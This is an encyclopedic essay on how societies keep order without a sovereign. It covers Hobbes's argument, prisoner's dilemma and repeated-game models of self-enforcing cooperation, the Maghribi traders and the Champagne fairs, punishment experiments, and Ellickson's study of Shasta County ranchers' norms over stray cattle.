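# Order without a sovereign through private protection and self-enforcing arrangements

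## What order without a sovereign means

Order without a sovereign is the condition of people who live mostly safe from attack, robbery and fraud although nobody among them is strong enough to make all the others obey. Anthropologists have described it among cattle herders on the upper Nile, and historians in medieval Iceland. Economists have described it in prisons and in trades that the police do not protect. Courts and police give people an obvious reason to keep promises and leave others' property alone. The puzzle in each of these places is why people do so without them, even when a promise has become inconvenient or a neighbor's cattle would be easy to take.

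A *sovereign* is an enforcer strong enough to overrule any other party in its territory, whether or not it is just. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who gave the puzzle its classic form, had a more powerful ruler in mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hobbes* describes his sovereign as a person or group with the power to decide every social and political issue. The less demanding definition is more useful for asking whether peace requires a sovereign. Under it, a warlord who can defeat anyone in his valley is a sovereign, even if he settles few disputes. *Order* means that people can mostly predict that nobody will attack, rob or cheat them. It can survive an occasional killing, and it can be grossly unfair.

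A *self-enforcing arrangement* is a set of rules that each party keeps because breaking them would leave it worse off, given how the others respond. It doesn't require goodwill, and the response may well be violent. *Private protection* is security against violence or fraud from a supplier other than the state, usually for payment. It shades into extortion, where the payment is for avoiding harm that the recipient himself would inflict. The economist Stergios Skaperdas (2001) argues in *The political economy of organized crime* that protection is difficult to trade because the buyer needs some way to enforce the deal, and the means of enforcement is exactly what he is buying, so the seller can use his weapons against the client.

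### Hobbes's argument

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, published in 1651, builds his case for a sovereign in chapter 13. He writes it as running prose, but it comes down to four premises:

1. **Rough equality.** People differ in strength, yet the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Nobody is safe merely because he is strong.
2. **Conflicting wants.** Two people who want the same thing, when only one can have it, become enemies.
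3. **Distrust that rewards striking first.** Anyone who plants or builds must expect others to come in force and take it. Waiting is dangerous, so the reasonable precaution is "anticipation": master the others before they attack. Some people also enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, so that even those who would be content with little cannot last long on defense alone.
4. **No common power.** Nobody stands above the parties who could punish an attacker or reassure someone who fears attack.

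The result is a war of every man against every man. Hobbes says war lasts as long as people know that others are disposed to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even when no one is fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. This is nearly the opposite of order as defined above. People don't farm, build or trade when they can't expect to keep the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

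Hobbes's reasoning is better than his evidence. He points to the householder who locks his chests even though laws and armed officers exist to avenge him, to peoples in America, whom he covers in a sentence, and to countries that have fallen into civil war, as his own had. The locked chests show that distrust survives under a state, but they are little evidence of how much worse things would be without one. Civil war may also be a poor guide to a society that never had a state, because its victims have lost one set of protections and have had no time to develop another.

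Hobbes's remaining example, kings, weakens his argument. He writes that kings have no power above them and face each other like gladiators with weapons pointing, yet because they uphold their subjects' industry, the misery of individuals does not follow. So by his own account, the lack of a common power is not enough to produce the worst outcome, and it also matters who the parties are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes’s Moral and Political Philosophy* similarly concedes that the real units in a state of nature would include families and clans as well as individuals, but adds that rivalry, distrust and pride may be just as disastrous among small groups.

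In Chapter 14, Hobbes extends the argument from robbery to promises. Suppose two people agree that each will do something for the other later. Hobbes concludes that whoever performs first only betrays himself to his enemy, because he has no assurance that the other will follow. His well-known verdict in Chapter 17 is that "covenants without the sword are merely words", in the modernized English of the Early Modern Texts edition.

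Chapter 15 contains the beginning of a different answer. Hobbes imagines a "fool" who asks why he should keep his side of a bargain, once the other party has performed, if he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes replies that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who declares it reasonable to cheat those who help him can join an alliance, or stay in one, only if its members make a mistake, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on their mistakes. This is a self-enforcing arrangement, though Hobbes doesn't call it one. It is hard to reconcile with chapter 14, where Hobbes denies that the party who performs first has any assurance that the other will follow. If the second party has good reason to perform, the first has at least some assurance. How much depends on whether the cheating would be discovered and whether the cheat needs the people who would hear of it.

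Arrangements for living without a sovereign do little about conflicting wants. They go to work on the other premises, and they do so at different points:

- **Norms among neighbors** reduce distrust. People who will share a fence for twenty years know one another's record and have a good name to lose.
- **Feud** attacks the reward for striking first. Killing a man does not remove the danger he posed, because his kinsmen are still there and now have a claim against the killer.
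- **Customary law** works around the missing common power by supplying a common judgment without a common force. Once everyone knows who is in the wrong, those willing to use force can gather on one side.
- **Constitutions among pirates and prison gangs** create a small common power and try to keep it on a leash. They deny a further claim of Hobbes's, that effective government must be undivided and unlimited.
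- **The sale of protection** gives up on equality. The protector is much stronger than his clients, though not stronger than everybody. Whether that halfway position can last is another matter; the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that competing protectors would end in a single dominant one.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the motive to strike first

Modern writers usually restate Hobbes using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers who sit in separate cells and get the same offer from a prosecutor. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can obtain only token sentences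 on a firearms charge.

Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If one prisoner's accomplice stays silent, confessing gets her freedom instead of a token sentence. If he confesses, confessing gets her early parole instead of the long sentence. The same is true for him, so even prisoners who are neither stupid nor malicious will both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

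Two herders who could each raid the other at night may be in the same position. Each would most like to raid without being raided, prefers mutual peace to mutual raiding, and would least like to stay home and lose the herd. If they rank the outcomes this way, each raids. Talking beforehand does not help, because each would still do better by breaking a promise to stay home.

Hobbes's heirs and their critics mainly dispute how far this picture fits real societies. In *Contractual nullification of economically-detrimental state-made laws*, the economist Bruce Benson (2006) observes that most arguments for the necessity of coercive backing are, explicitly or not, prisoner's dilemma arguments that assume the game is played once. Many dealings are repeated, however, and under some conditions repetition makes cooperation advantageous. When the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had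 two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950, the players did not settle into constant betrayal. Benson adds that people without a state can rely on trust or on private recourse, meaning a credible sanction from someone other than the state.

The point holds up well for trade, which supplies most of his examples. He reports that Vietnamese entrepreneurs test a new partner with a small order and raise the stakes only if it goes well. Such small trials are harder to arrange when the risk is violence. A man who loses his life or his whole herd in the first round cannot punish anyone in the second, so someone else has to do it for him.

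The motive to strike first is a separate problem, though people often treat it as part of the dilemma. Each side prefers peace even to a successful attack, but fear alone is enough to end it. The nearest textbook model is the stag hunt in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Two hunters can catch a deer only together, each can catch a hare alone, and each prefers a share of the deer. But a hunter who doubts that her partner will stay at his post may go after the hare, because otherwise she risks catching nothing.

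A made-up example shows how little fear it can take for armed neighbors to attack each other, even when both would do best under peace. Suppose mutual peace is worth 3 to each household, attacking an unprepared neighbor 2, a fight in which both attack 1, and waiting peacefully while the neighbor attacks 0. If a household puts the chance of attack at *q*, waiting is worth 3(1 − *q*) on average and attacking is worth 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, so waiting is better as long as *q* is below one half. If surprise is more deadly, and a household caught waiting gets −10, the threshold falls to one in twelve. A household that is eleven-twelfths sure its neighbor won't attack then does equally well by waiting or attacking, and any more doubt makes attacking better. The neighbor can make the same calculation, which gives him a new reason to be afraid.

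The two problems call for different solutions. A herder in the prisoner's dilemma would raid even if he were certain that the other would stay home, so someone has to make raiding worse for him than staying home. A household facing the second problem needs reassurance, which can come from walls, warning, hostages, or a go-between whom both sides believe. Hobbes seems to have had both problems in mind, since he names competition for gain and distrust as separate causes of quarrel, along with glory. Scholars disagree about what causes the conflict in his argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some blame shortsightedness, some a prisoner's dilemma among perfectly rational people, and some the passions of a proud or spiteful few.

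### No state, courts without force, and a state in the background

Hobbes's condition of nature has no agency with recognized authority to settle disputes and no effective power to enforce decisions. Real cases differ in which of the two was missing, and arguments about order without a sovereign go wrong when they treat all the cases as the same.

**No state exists.** The Nuer, cattle herders of the southern Sudan, had no ruler with the authority or power to govern them. In *The Nuer*, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard (1940) wrote that they had no government and called their condition "an ordered anarchy". After a killing, a ritual specialist known as the leopard-skin chief sheltered the killer and pressed the dead man's kin to accept cattle instead of revenge, but he gave no judgment and could compel nobody. In *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan*, Evans-Pritchard (1940) reports that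 compensation for a killing was possible only within a tribe, that the remedy between tribes was war, and that raids on the neighboring Dinka were very frequent.

Even here a state was involved. British forces broke Nuer resistance in operations between 1928 and 1930, and the colonial government then requested and largely paid for Evans-Pritchard's research. He admitted that he had no regular informants and that the circumstances had made an adequate study impossible. Some of what he wrote about feud is therefore probably a reconstruction of how it had worked shortly before.

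**There are public courts but no public enforcer.** Medieval Iceland had an assembly that made law and courts that applied it, but the winner of a case had to carry out the sentence himself. The economist David Friedman notes that in one sense all Icelandic law was civil law, because prosecution was always private. *Viking Age Iceland Privatization of Power in the Tenth Century* (2022) describes farmers obtaining chieftains' support in exchange for services and other things of value, with no taxes to fund a state enforcer. Iceland attracts partisans, so accounts of it call for care. Gogłoza, in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, accepts that Icelanders made, judged and enforced law privately, but criticizes the modern anarchists who look to the past for examples.

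**A state exists, but people cannot or do not use it.** Sicily has had police and courts throughout the history of the mafia, which Skaperdas traces back at least to the unification of Italy in the nineteenth century. The mafia's clients have included landowners, orange growers and drug traffickers. Some people cannot turn to the state because their business is illegal. Skaperdas reports that by the 1960s American bookmakers were paying the Mafia for insurance against other gangsters and against customers who would not pay. Prisoners who deal in contraband cannot turn to the state either. Others could go to court but choose not to, like the ranchers of Shasta County, California, who settle most quarrels over stray cattle among themselves.

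The best-documented cases have a state in the background, which makes them weaker evidence that order can exist without a sovereign. A rancher who settles a dispute with his neighbor knows that the neighbor would go to prison for burning down his barn. Because the state deters the worst acts, informal norms only have to govern the rest. In a prison, the authorities supply the walls, the food and most of the guards, so a gang that keeps the peace on the yard does only a small part of a government's work. A background state also limits how strong any private enforcer can grow, so these cases don't show one of the likelier ways such an arrangement could end, which is an enforcer becoming strong enough to take over.

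Private groups also use the state's force against their rivals. Skaperdas describes how Colombia's Cali cartel secretly helped to pay for the special forces that hunted down Pablo Escobar, leader of the rival Medellín cartel. In Mexico, the general in charge of the national campaign against drugs turned out to be on the payroll of the Juárez cartel, and his celebrated drug busts had hit the rival Tijuana cartel. Anyone who uses such groups as evidence about life without a sovereign has to separate what they did themselves from what the state did for them.

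The state can undermine private arrangements as well as support them. If a gang collapses after police raid it and jail its leaders, that does not show it would have collapsed if left alone. Pirates got little help from the state in keeping order on board, since they could take no dispute to court and every navy was their enemy, but the danger the state posed gave them a strong motive to cooperate.

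| Case | Place and date | Who enforces | Sanction | State behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuer | Southern Sudan, before the conquest of 1928–30 | The victim's close kin | Revenge, or payment in cattle | No |
| Montenegrin tribes | Montenegro, up to the mid-nineteenth century | Clans | Revenge, or blood payment | Only a weak one |
| Icelandic Commonwealth | Iceland, about 930–1262 | The winning party and its allies | Fines and outlawry | Courts, but no public enforcer |
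| Pirate crews | Atlantic and Indian Oceans, early eighteenth century | The crew and its elected officers | Loss of office, marooning, death | Hostile states |
| Ranchers | Shasta County, California, 1980s | Neighbors | Gossip, then self-help against property | Yes, seldom used |
| Prison gangs | California, since the 1950s | Gangs, each answerable for its members | Exclusion and beatings | Yes, it runs the prison |
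| Mafia | Sicily, since the 1860s | Mafia groups | Threats and violence | Yes, with weak reach and some collusion |

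## When cooperation enforces itself

In a single prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If the same two people expect to meet again, cheating can also hurt the cheater, because the victim can refuse to cooperate next time. Both have reason to stay honest when they would lose more from that refusal than they would gain by cheating.

### What it costs to lose a partner

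Game theorists label the four payoffs of the dilemma with letters. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets the temptation, *T* = 5. Two cooperators get the reward, *R* = 3 each, and two cheaters get the punishment, *P* = 1 each. Someone who cooperates while the other cheats gets the sucker's payoff, *S* = 0.

The *discount factor*, written δ, is what a payoff in the next round is worth today, as a fraction of its full value. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. Suppose a trader values next year's profit at 95 percent of this year's and thinks there is a 50 percent chance he will still be dealing with the same partner. His δ is 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475.

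Now suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats, and after that never cooperates again. The two possible futures are worth:

- Cooperating throughout: *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ)
- Cheating now: *T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + … = *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when *R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

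The trader with a δ of 0.475 falls just below the threshold, so he cheats. The victim's loss, *S*, isn't in the formula, which depends only on what the cheat gains and what he loses later.

The threat is credible because, once the partnership has broken down, each side expects the other to cheat and can do no better than cheat in return. Two people who expect each other to cheat from the start will also cheat forever, however patient they are, so a high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Cooperation also unravels if both players know which round is the last. Neither has any future cooperation to lose in that round, so both will cheat. Since they know this in advance, they will also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first.

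So far the victim always knows that he has been wronged. But a buyer who receives damp wool may not be able to tell whether the seller cheated him or it rained on the way. If cheating comes to light only with probability *q*, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and the condition becomes

*T* − *R* ≤ *q* · δ(*R* − *P*)/(1 − δ).

With the same payoffs, this reduces to δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*). If cheating is always discovered, the required δ is again 0.5. If only one cheat in four is discovered, *q* is 0.25 and the required δ rises to 0.8, and at one in ten it is about 0.91. A harsher penalty could make up for poor detection, but withdrawing cooperation can only reduce the cheat's payoff from 3 to 1. Permanent withdrawal is also a drastic response to what may have been an accident, a problem that societies with feuds had to deal with.

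A cheat who can find new partners is harder to deter. If he earns 2.5 a round elsewhere instead of 1, the threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5), which is again 0.8. If strangers treat him as well as his old partner did, the threshold is 1, and no amount of patience will keep him honest. When new partners are plentiful, the threat works only if people he has never wronged also turn him away.

### When strangers punish

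Community enforcement, in which people other than the victim punish a wrongdoer, can work even if the same two traders never meet twice. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove this for a community in which everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. Under their rule, a trader cheats any partner who broke the rules in the previous round and deals honestly with everyone else. The offender must accept this punishment, after which he is back in good standing. With the payoffs above, a trader who cheats gains 2 today but gets 0 instead of 3 tomorrow, so the rule deters him if 2 ≤ 3δ, or δ ≥ 2/3.

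The stranger has two reasons to punish the offender by cheating him. He gets 5 instead of 3, and if he lets the offender off, he becomes an offender himself and the next trader will cheat him. In a boycott, punishing means turning down a profitable deal, so only the second reason applies.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori studied how much people need to know about one another for cooperation to enforce itself. At one extreme, they know only what has happened to them personally and can't recognize their partners. Cooperation is still possible, by a mechanism that later writers call contagion. Each person cooperates until someone cheats him, then cheats everyone he meets. His victims do the same, so the cheating spreads until it comes back to the person who started it. This prospect deters anyone patient enough to care about being cheated later.

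This result is ingenious, but it is doubtful that any large society works that way. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of this branch of game theory, explains that softer versions of contagion, in which cooperation restarts from time to time, can survive occasional mistakes but not a few people who always cheat. If each person in a population of a thousand has a one percent chance of being an incorrigible cheat, there will be about ten of them, but nobody will know whether the number is eight or thirteen. One more cheat hardly changes how everyone else behaves, so an ordinary person can join them and lose almost nothing. Others can make the same calculation, and in a large enough population cooperation collapses, however patient people are. Recognizing faces does not help if any two people meet only rarely.

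Wolitzky reports that cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions if partners can tell each other who is in good standing before they deal, because each meeting then spreads news about the whole population. Similarly, Kandori's other main result is that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a license, that others update systematically according to how he behaves.

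Some evidence from East Africa, which Wolitzky reviews, suggests that people behave better when others can identify them. In experiments in Kampala, Uganda, people were as generous to other ethnic groups as to their own when the recipient could not see who was giving. When the recipient could, they gave substantially more to their own group. The researchers inferred that people feared punishment within the group, although the recipient had no way to punish them. A prisoner's dilemma with a third party who could punish gave similar results. In western Kenya, school committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and the schools had less money. Both countries have governments, so the studies show how people enforce small obligations rather than how they keep the peace.

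### A record-keeper without force

Word of mouth runs out when merchants come from hundreds of miles apart. Milgrom and colleagues ask what kind of institution could fill the gap without an army or a police force. They take their inspiration from the *law merchant*, the commercial customs of medieval Europe, and from the fairs of Champagne, the leading center of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. In their model, "law merchant" is also the name of a judge who keeps records. Each deal goes through five steps:

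1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether his partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader whose partner cheated him can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made the inquiry in step 1.
4. The judge, who in the basic model is honest and never wrong, awards damages. The cheat can pay or refuse, and nobody can force him.
5. The judge records any damages left unpaid.

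No one deals honestly with a trader who has an unpaid judgment. A trader who cheats will therefore pay the damages as long as they are less than the value of his future trade. The damages must be large enough to wipe out the gain from cheating and to make complaining worthwhile for the victim, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than disappear.

In one of the paper's examples, traders can stay honest even though cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal. An inquiry costs a third of the profit on a deal, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. If an honest deal is worth 1, cheating gains an extra 6. With a δ of 0.9, future trade is worth (1 − 1/3) × 0.9/0.1, which is also 6, so traders have just enough reason to stay honest.

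The link between steps 1 and 3 gives each trader a reason of his own to check his partner's record. Checking helps deter cheats who would otherwise prey on others, but he would prefer to leave that expense to somebody else. Because he can't complain later unless he has checked, he does it to protect himself. As long as everyone behaves honestly, nobody has to pay for a complaint or a judgment, and the inquiries are the system's only running cost.

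A dishonest judge could threaten to report a false debt unless an honest trader pays him a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can refuse to pay if they expect that anyone who pays once will face demands forever. They found it harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a real debt, and leave that problem unsolved. With modern rating systems, the difficulty is instead getting victims to report honestly. Wolitzky describes how eBay sellers used to answer bad ratings from buyers with bad ratings of their own. In 2008 eBay switched to a system in which only sellers received ratings.

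The model is less convincing as history. By Milgrom and colleagues' own account, the fairs controlled who came in and out and locked up merchants caught cheating. That is force, even if it could not reach a merchant who had already gone home. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, the economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) conclude that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. If they are right, the fairs are not an example of the model. The proof still shows that record-keeping without force could support trade, but not that it did so in Champagne.

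Milgrom and colleagues also propose that states took over because a court that can seize a cheat's property spares every trader from checking every partner, and the savings grew as trade did. On this view, the state lowered the cost of commerce that was already possible without it.

### The Maghribi traders

The best-known historical case for community enforcement comes from the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who operated around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, and an agent could easily steal the goods or lie about the price they had fetched. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, the economist Avner Greif (1989) argued that the traders kept their agents honest through what he called a coalition, in which an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the business of the others.

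In Greif (2012), *The Maghribi traders*, merchants refuse to hire a known cheat, even at a discount, out of self-interest. An agent whom nobody else will hire has little left to lose, so he is more likely to cheat his next employer than an agent with a good name. Each merchant avoids him for his own safety, and nobody needs to punish merchants who fail to join in. But this works only if merchants expect one another to avoid the cheat. If they expect only the victim to drop him, he still has a career to protect, and other merchants have no reason to avoid him. Greif believes that merchants in Genoa expected only the victim to drop a cheat and relied more on courts.

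His evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a store of discarded papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, object that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed. They find that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. Some traders had networks of trusted associates, but these were not exclusive and had no clear membership. They see no sign that the Maghribis were more collectivist than Europeans.

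Greif's reply goes through the disputed letters one at a time. In one case, word spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled another man's money. Edwards and Ogilvie take this for a court case because Abūn complains about what someone had heard in the "court" of the head of the Jewish academy. Greif answers that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather. Abūn wrote that an old associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and that nobody "in these lands" would be his partner. In another case, a merchant named Ya‘qūb appealed to a court several times against an agent in Tunisia without result, then threatened to make the affair known to Jewish communities "in east and west". The agent reported that people turned hostile and that his debtors withheld payment.

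These letters are good evidence that news of misconduct traveled and that people who had not suffered from the misconduct acted on the news. They are much weaker evidence of how much reputation mattered compared with the courts. Greif counts 818 published documents connected with known traders, of which 26 are court documents. He says that the works his critics cite contain only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Edwards and Ogilvie respond that the surviving papers are too skewed a sample for such counts to mean much, and Greif himself notes that nobody deposited them systematically. He also complains that in 2008 his critics had found widespread use of the law in the same documents.

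The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Greif says he never denied that the Maghribis went to court, and he rejects the idea that they were a closed, monolithic group. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that informal sanctions helped to enforce contracts. The traders are a reasonable example of reputation supporting trade with courts nearby, but they do little to show that reputation can replace courts.

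### Why size matters

The economist Avinash Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, asks how self-enforced honesty changes as the trading world expands. He imagines traders spread around a circle. They meet near neighbors more often than distant strangers, but they gain more from trading with strangers, whose goods and skills differ more from their own. News of cheating also travels less reliably over long distances. If the circle is small, all traders can be honest with one another. Beyond a critical size, they are honest only with partners who are close enough, and the range of honest trade is likely to shrink as the world grows further. In a larger world, a cheat can find more people who haven't heard about him, so the threat of a bad reputation is weaker even in dealings with near neighbors.

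The earlier formula shows roughly how community size affects honesty. Suppose that news of a theft reaches 25 people, whatever the size of the community. If the thief has a hundred potential partners, the probability that the next one has heard is about 0.25, and the required δ is 0.8. With a thousand potential partners, the probability falls to 0.025 and the required δ rises to nearly 0.98. For honesty to survive growth, the number of people who hear the news has to grow with the population.

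Size has some advantages too. Milgrom and colleagues point out that exclusion from the largest market hurts a cheat the most. A small fair that tried to compete with Champagne would have attracted merchants who came once, cheated and went back to the bigger fair, where their reputations were intact. So a small community with an open border may be in the worst position, since its members know one another well but can't do much to punish a visitor.

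### Who pays for punishment

Punishing a cheat benefits everyone who might have been his next victim, but the burden falls on whoever does it. Each person would prefer to leave the job to someone else, and if everyone does, the threat of punishment is empty. In the models above, people punish because it is profitable, because it is tied to a service that people want, or because they are threatened if they shirk. Experimenters have tested whether real people will pay to punish without any of these incentives.

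Experimenters usually study cooperation in groups with a *public goods game*, a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and shares it equally among the players, including those who gave nothing. The group does best if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by keeping his own tokens.

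In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose between two versions of the game in each of thirty rounds. Players could contribute in both versions, but only one let them spend tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Only about a third chose the version with sanctions at first. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which adapted the game for language models, reports that 92.9 percent of the human players chose it in the final rounds and that the average human contribution was 18.3 tokens out of 20.

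People evidently can come to prefer a group with sanctions, even if they dislike the idea at first. But the participants did not have to build that group themselves. The laboratory's software identified free riders without error, took away their tokens and left them no way to resist, advantages that a person punishing an armed neighbor does not have.

Punishment can also fall on the wrong people. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same experiment with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, from Boston and Copenhagen to Muscat and Chengdu. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the pot paid each member 0.4 tokens. As in the earlier study, each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

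Players everywhere punished free riders. In some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, and in a few, they punished them about as heavily as free riders. As a result of this antisocial punishment, average contributions when punishment was available ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to under 6 in Athens, and in some places the benefit of sanctions was canceled out. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, fare dodging and similar behavior. This pattern comes from only sixteen groups of participants and can't establish causation, but it gives some reason to doubt that private sanctions will work best where the state is weakest.

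### What the theory requires

Two partners who deal only with each other can do without shared information. A larger community needs all six of these conditions:

- **Repeated dealings.** People must expect to go on meeting somebody who will treat them according to their record, with no last round that everyone can see coming.
- **Known identity.** A cheat who can come back under a new name escapes his record. Wolitzky notes that communities can discourage this by giving newcomers worse terms until they have earned better ones, but honest newcomers then pay as well.
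- **Shared information.** News of cheating must reach the people whom the cheat will deal with next, and it must be accurate enough that they don't punish the wrong person.
- **Patience.** The future must count for enough. Somebody who is starving, or who expects to die or leave soon, has a low δ whatever his character.
- **A sanction that hurts.** Exclusion deters only those who need the group, and a raider who can take what he wants by force may not need it. Models of fighting over resources deal with him directly.
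- **Someone willing to impose it.** This person must find punishing worth the cost and must be able to survive the attempt.

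## Norms among neighbors

Ranchers in Shasta County, in far northern California, have most of what people need to cooperate without outside enforcement. They expect to live beside the same families for decades, they can tell who owns a cow by its brand, and they gossip. In *Of Coase and Cattle*, the law professor Robert Ellickson (1986) studied how they handle common disputes over cattle that stray into a neighbor's field.

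He carried out 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners in and around the foothills northeast of Redding: eleven cattle ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", rural home lots that are usually five to forty acres. The others were with people who might deal with strays in their work, such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He did not pick the landowners at random, and he suspected a few of embellishing their stories, so he compared their accounts with one another and with court files.

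He chose the county because its law on stray cattle varied from place to place. In *open range*, a rancher usually owes nothing if his cattle accidentally wander onto unfenced land, but in *closed range* he must pay for the damage even if he was careful. The county's elected Board of Supervisors can turn open range into closed, and in 1973 it did so for 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain.

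Stray cattle are also the main example in a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing, changing who is liable will not affect how people use their land. Suppose strays would eat $500 worth of crops a year and a fence costs $300 a year. If the rancher is liable, he builds the fence. If he isn't, the farmer gains by paying him anything between $300 and $500 to build it. The fence is built in both cases, and liability affects only who pays for it.

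Ellickson found that the law indeed made no difference to the fences, but this was because neighbors ignored the legal rule rather than bargaining around it. Learning and enforcing the rule cost more than the lost grass was worth.

Of the 25 landowners he asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in, though a recent political fight had taught many of them. Neither the landowners nor the legal specialists knew all the rules. The landowners believed that cattlemen "have the rights" in open range, but a rancher there is liable if his animals break through a proper fence or if he drives them onto someone's land on purpose. Legal specialists did worse in some respects, since they tended to think, wrongly, that a rancher in closed range would be liable only if he had been careless.

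Nearly everyone accepted the norm that an owner is responsible for his animals, in both open and closed range. One rancher paid for a neighbor's ruined corn because he "felt responsible", and had to work hard to get the neighbor to take the money.

### From a phone call to a dead cow

A victim has a range of responses, which run roughly from mild to severe:

1. He puts up with it. He phones the owner, who fetches the animal, apologizes and thanks him. Nobody mentions money, even if the victim ends up feeding the stray for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100. Thousands of deer jump the same fences every winter, so people are used to losing some grass.
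2. He keeps count. If the strays always come from the same side, he remembers, but he sets them against whatever else the two neighbors owe each other over water, fence repairs and other favors. Larry Brennan, who kept a few horses, lost hay worth $300 to $500 to the cattle of a big rancher named Frank Ellis. He turned down Ellis's offer of replacement hay, partly because he thought that having Ellis in his debt would give him some leverage.
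3. He complains to the owner once the account is too far out of balance.
4. He gossips. One resident spread the word about a rancher who had been "impolite" when collecting his strays, and got an apology.
5. He makes a threat. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill an animal if it came back. Others simply drove the cattle somewhere inconvenient for the owner.
6. He harms the animal. Ellickson learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle. A rancher said he had castrated a neighbor's bull after a law enforcement official promised to have "deaf ears".
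7. He goes to law. In most years nobody in the county filed a suit over stray livestock, and an adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall one rancher's claim for trespass damage in twenty years.

Killing a trespassing cow is a crime in California, yet Ellickson ranks it as less serious than reporting the matter to the county or claiming money. Residents thought it fair to "get even", whereas hiring a lawyer escalated the conflict. A reader reviewing his later book for the blog Astral Codex Ten explains why a victim might destroy property rather than take it. A victim who keeps the cow profits from the quarrel and may look like an aggressor, which could start a feud. He can also adjust the amount of harm more easily, since he can wound a cow but can't seize part of one.

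### Heinz against Ellis

Doug Heinz, a craftsman from southern California, moved to a twenty-acre ranchette near the hamlet of Oak Run in 1978. His house was about a mile from the ranch of Frank Ellis, who by 1981 was letting two to three thousand cattle roam in an area where nearly everyone else fenced theirs in. Ellis refused an interview, so this account comes mostly from Heinz and the neighbors. The names of private individuals are pseudonyms.

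In 1979 a few of Ellis's cattle got through Heinz's barbed-wire fence three or four times. Heinz phoned, as a good neighbor should. Ellis's men chased the cows around the field to tire them, pushed them back out through the fence and left the damage unrepaired. One snowy day they dropped hay for 200 cattle in Heinz's driveway, and the herd frightened his children. Heinz bought a shotgun, called the sheriff and, according to Ellis, began to warn of "dead cattle".

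The next time cattle broke in, Heinz kept three of them for three months without telling Ellis. He gave them back when Ellis indicated that he would pay for their keep, but Ellis then refused to pay. In January 1981 Heinz sued for $750. Eight days later Ellis sued him for $11,500, accusing him of shooting two cows and claiming for the weight the three captive animals had lost. Heinz denied the shooting. They settled in December, and Ellis's insurance company paid Heinz $300 in damages and $100 toward his lawyer's fees.

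The neighbors had meanwhile tried gossip. Ellis didn't care what ranchette owners thought of him, so they reported him to the county Cattlemen's Association, expecting him to care what other big ranchers thought, but he didn't care about that either. At least eight ranchette owners built fences at their own expense to keep his herds out. Others reportedly stole his cattle, and one resident proposed a T-shirt reading "Eat Ellis Beef. Everyone in Oak Run Does!"

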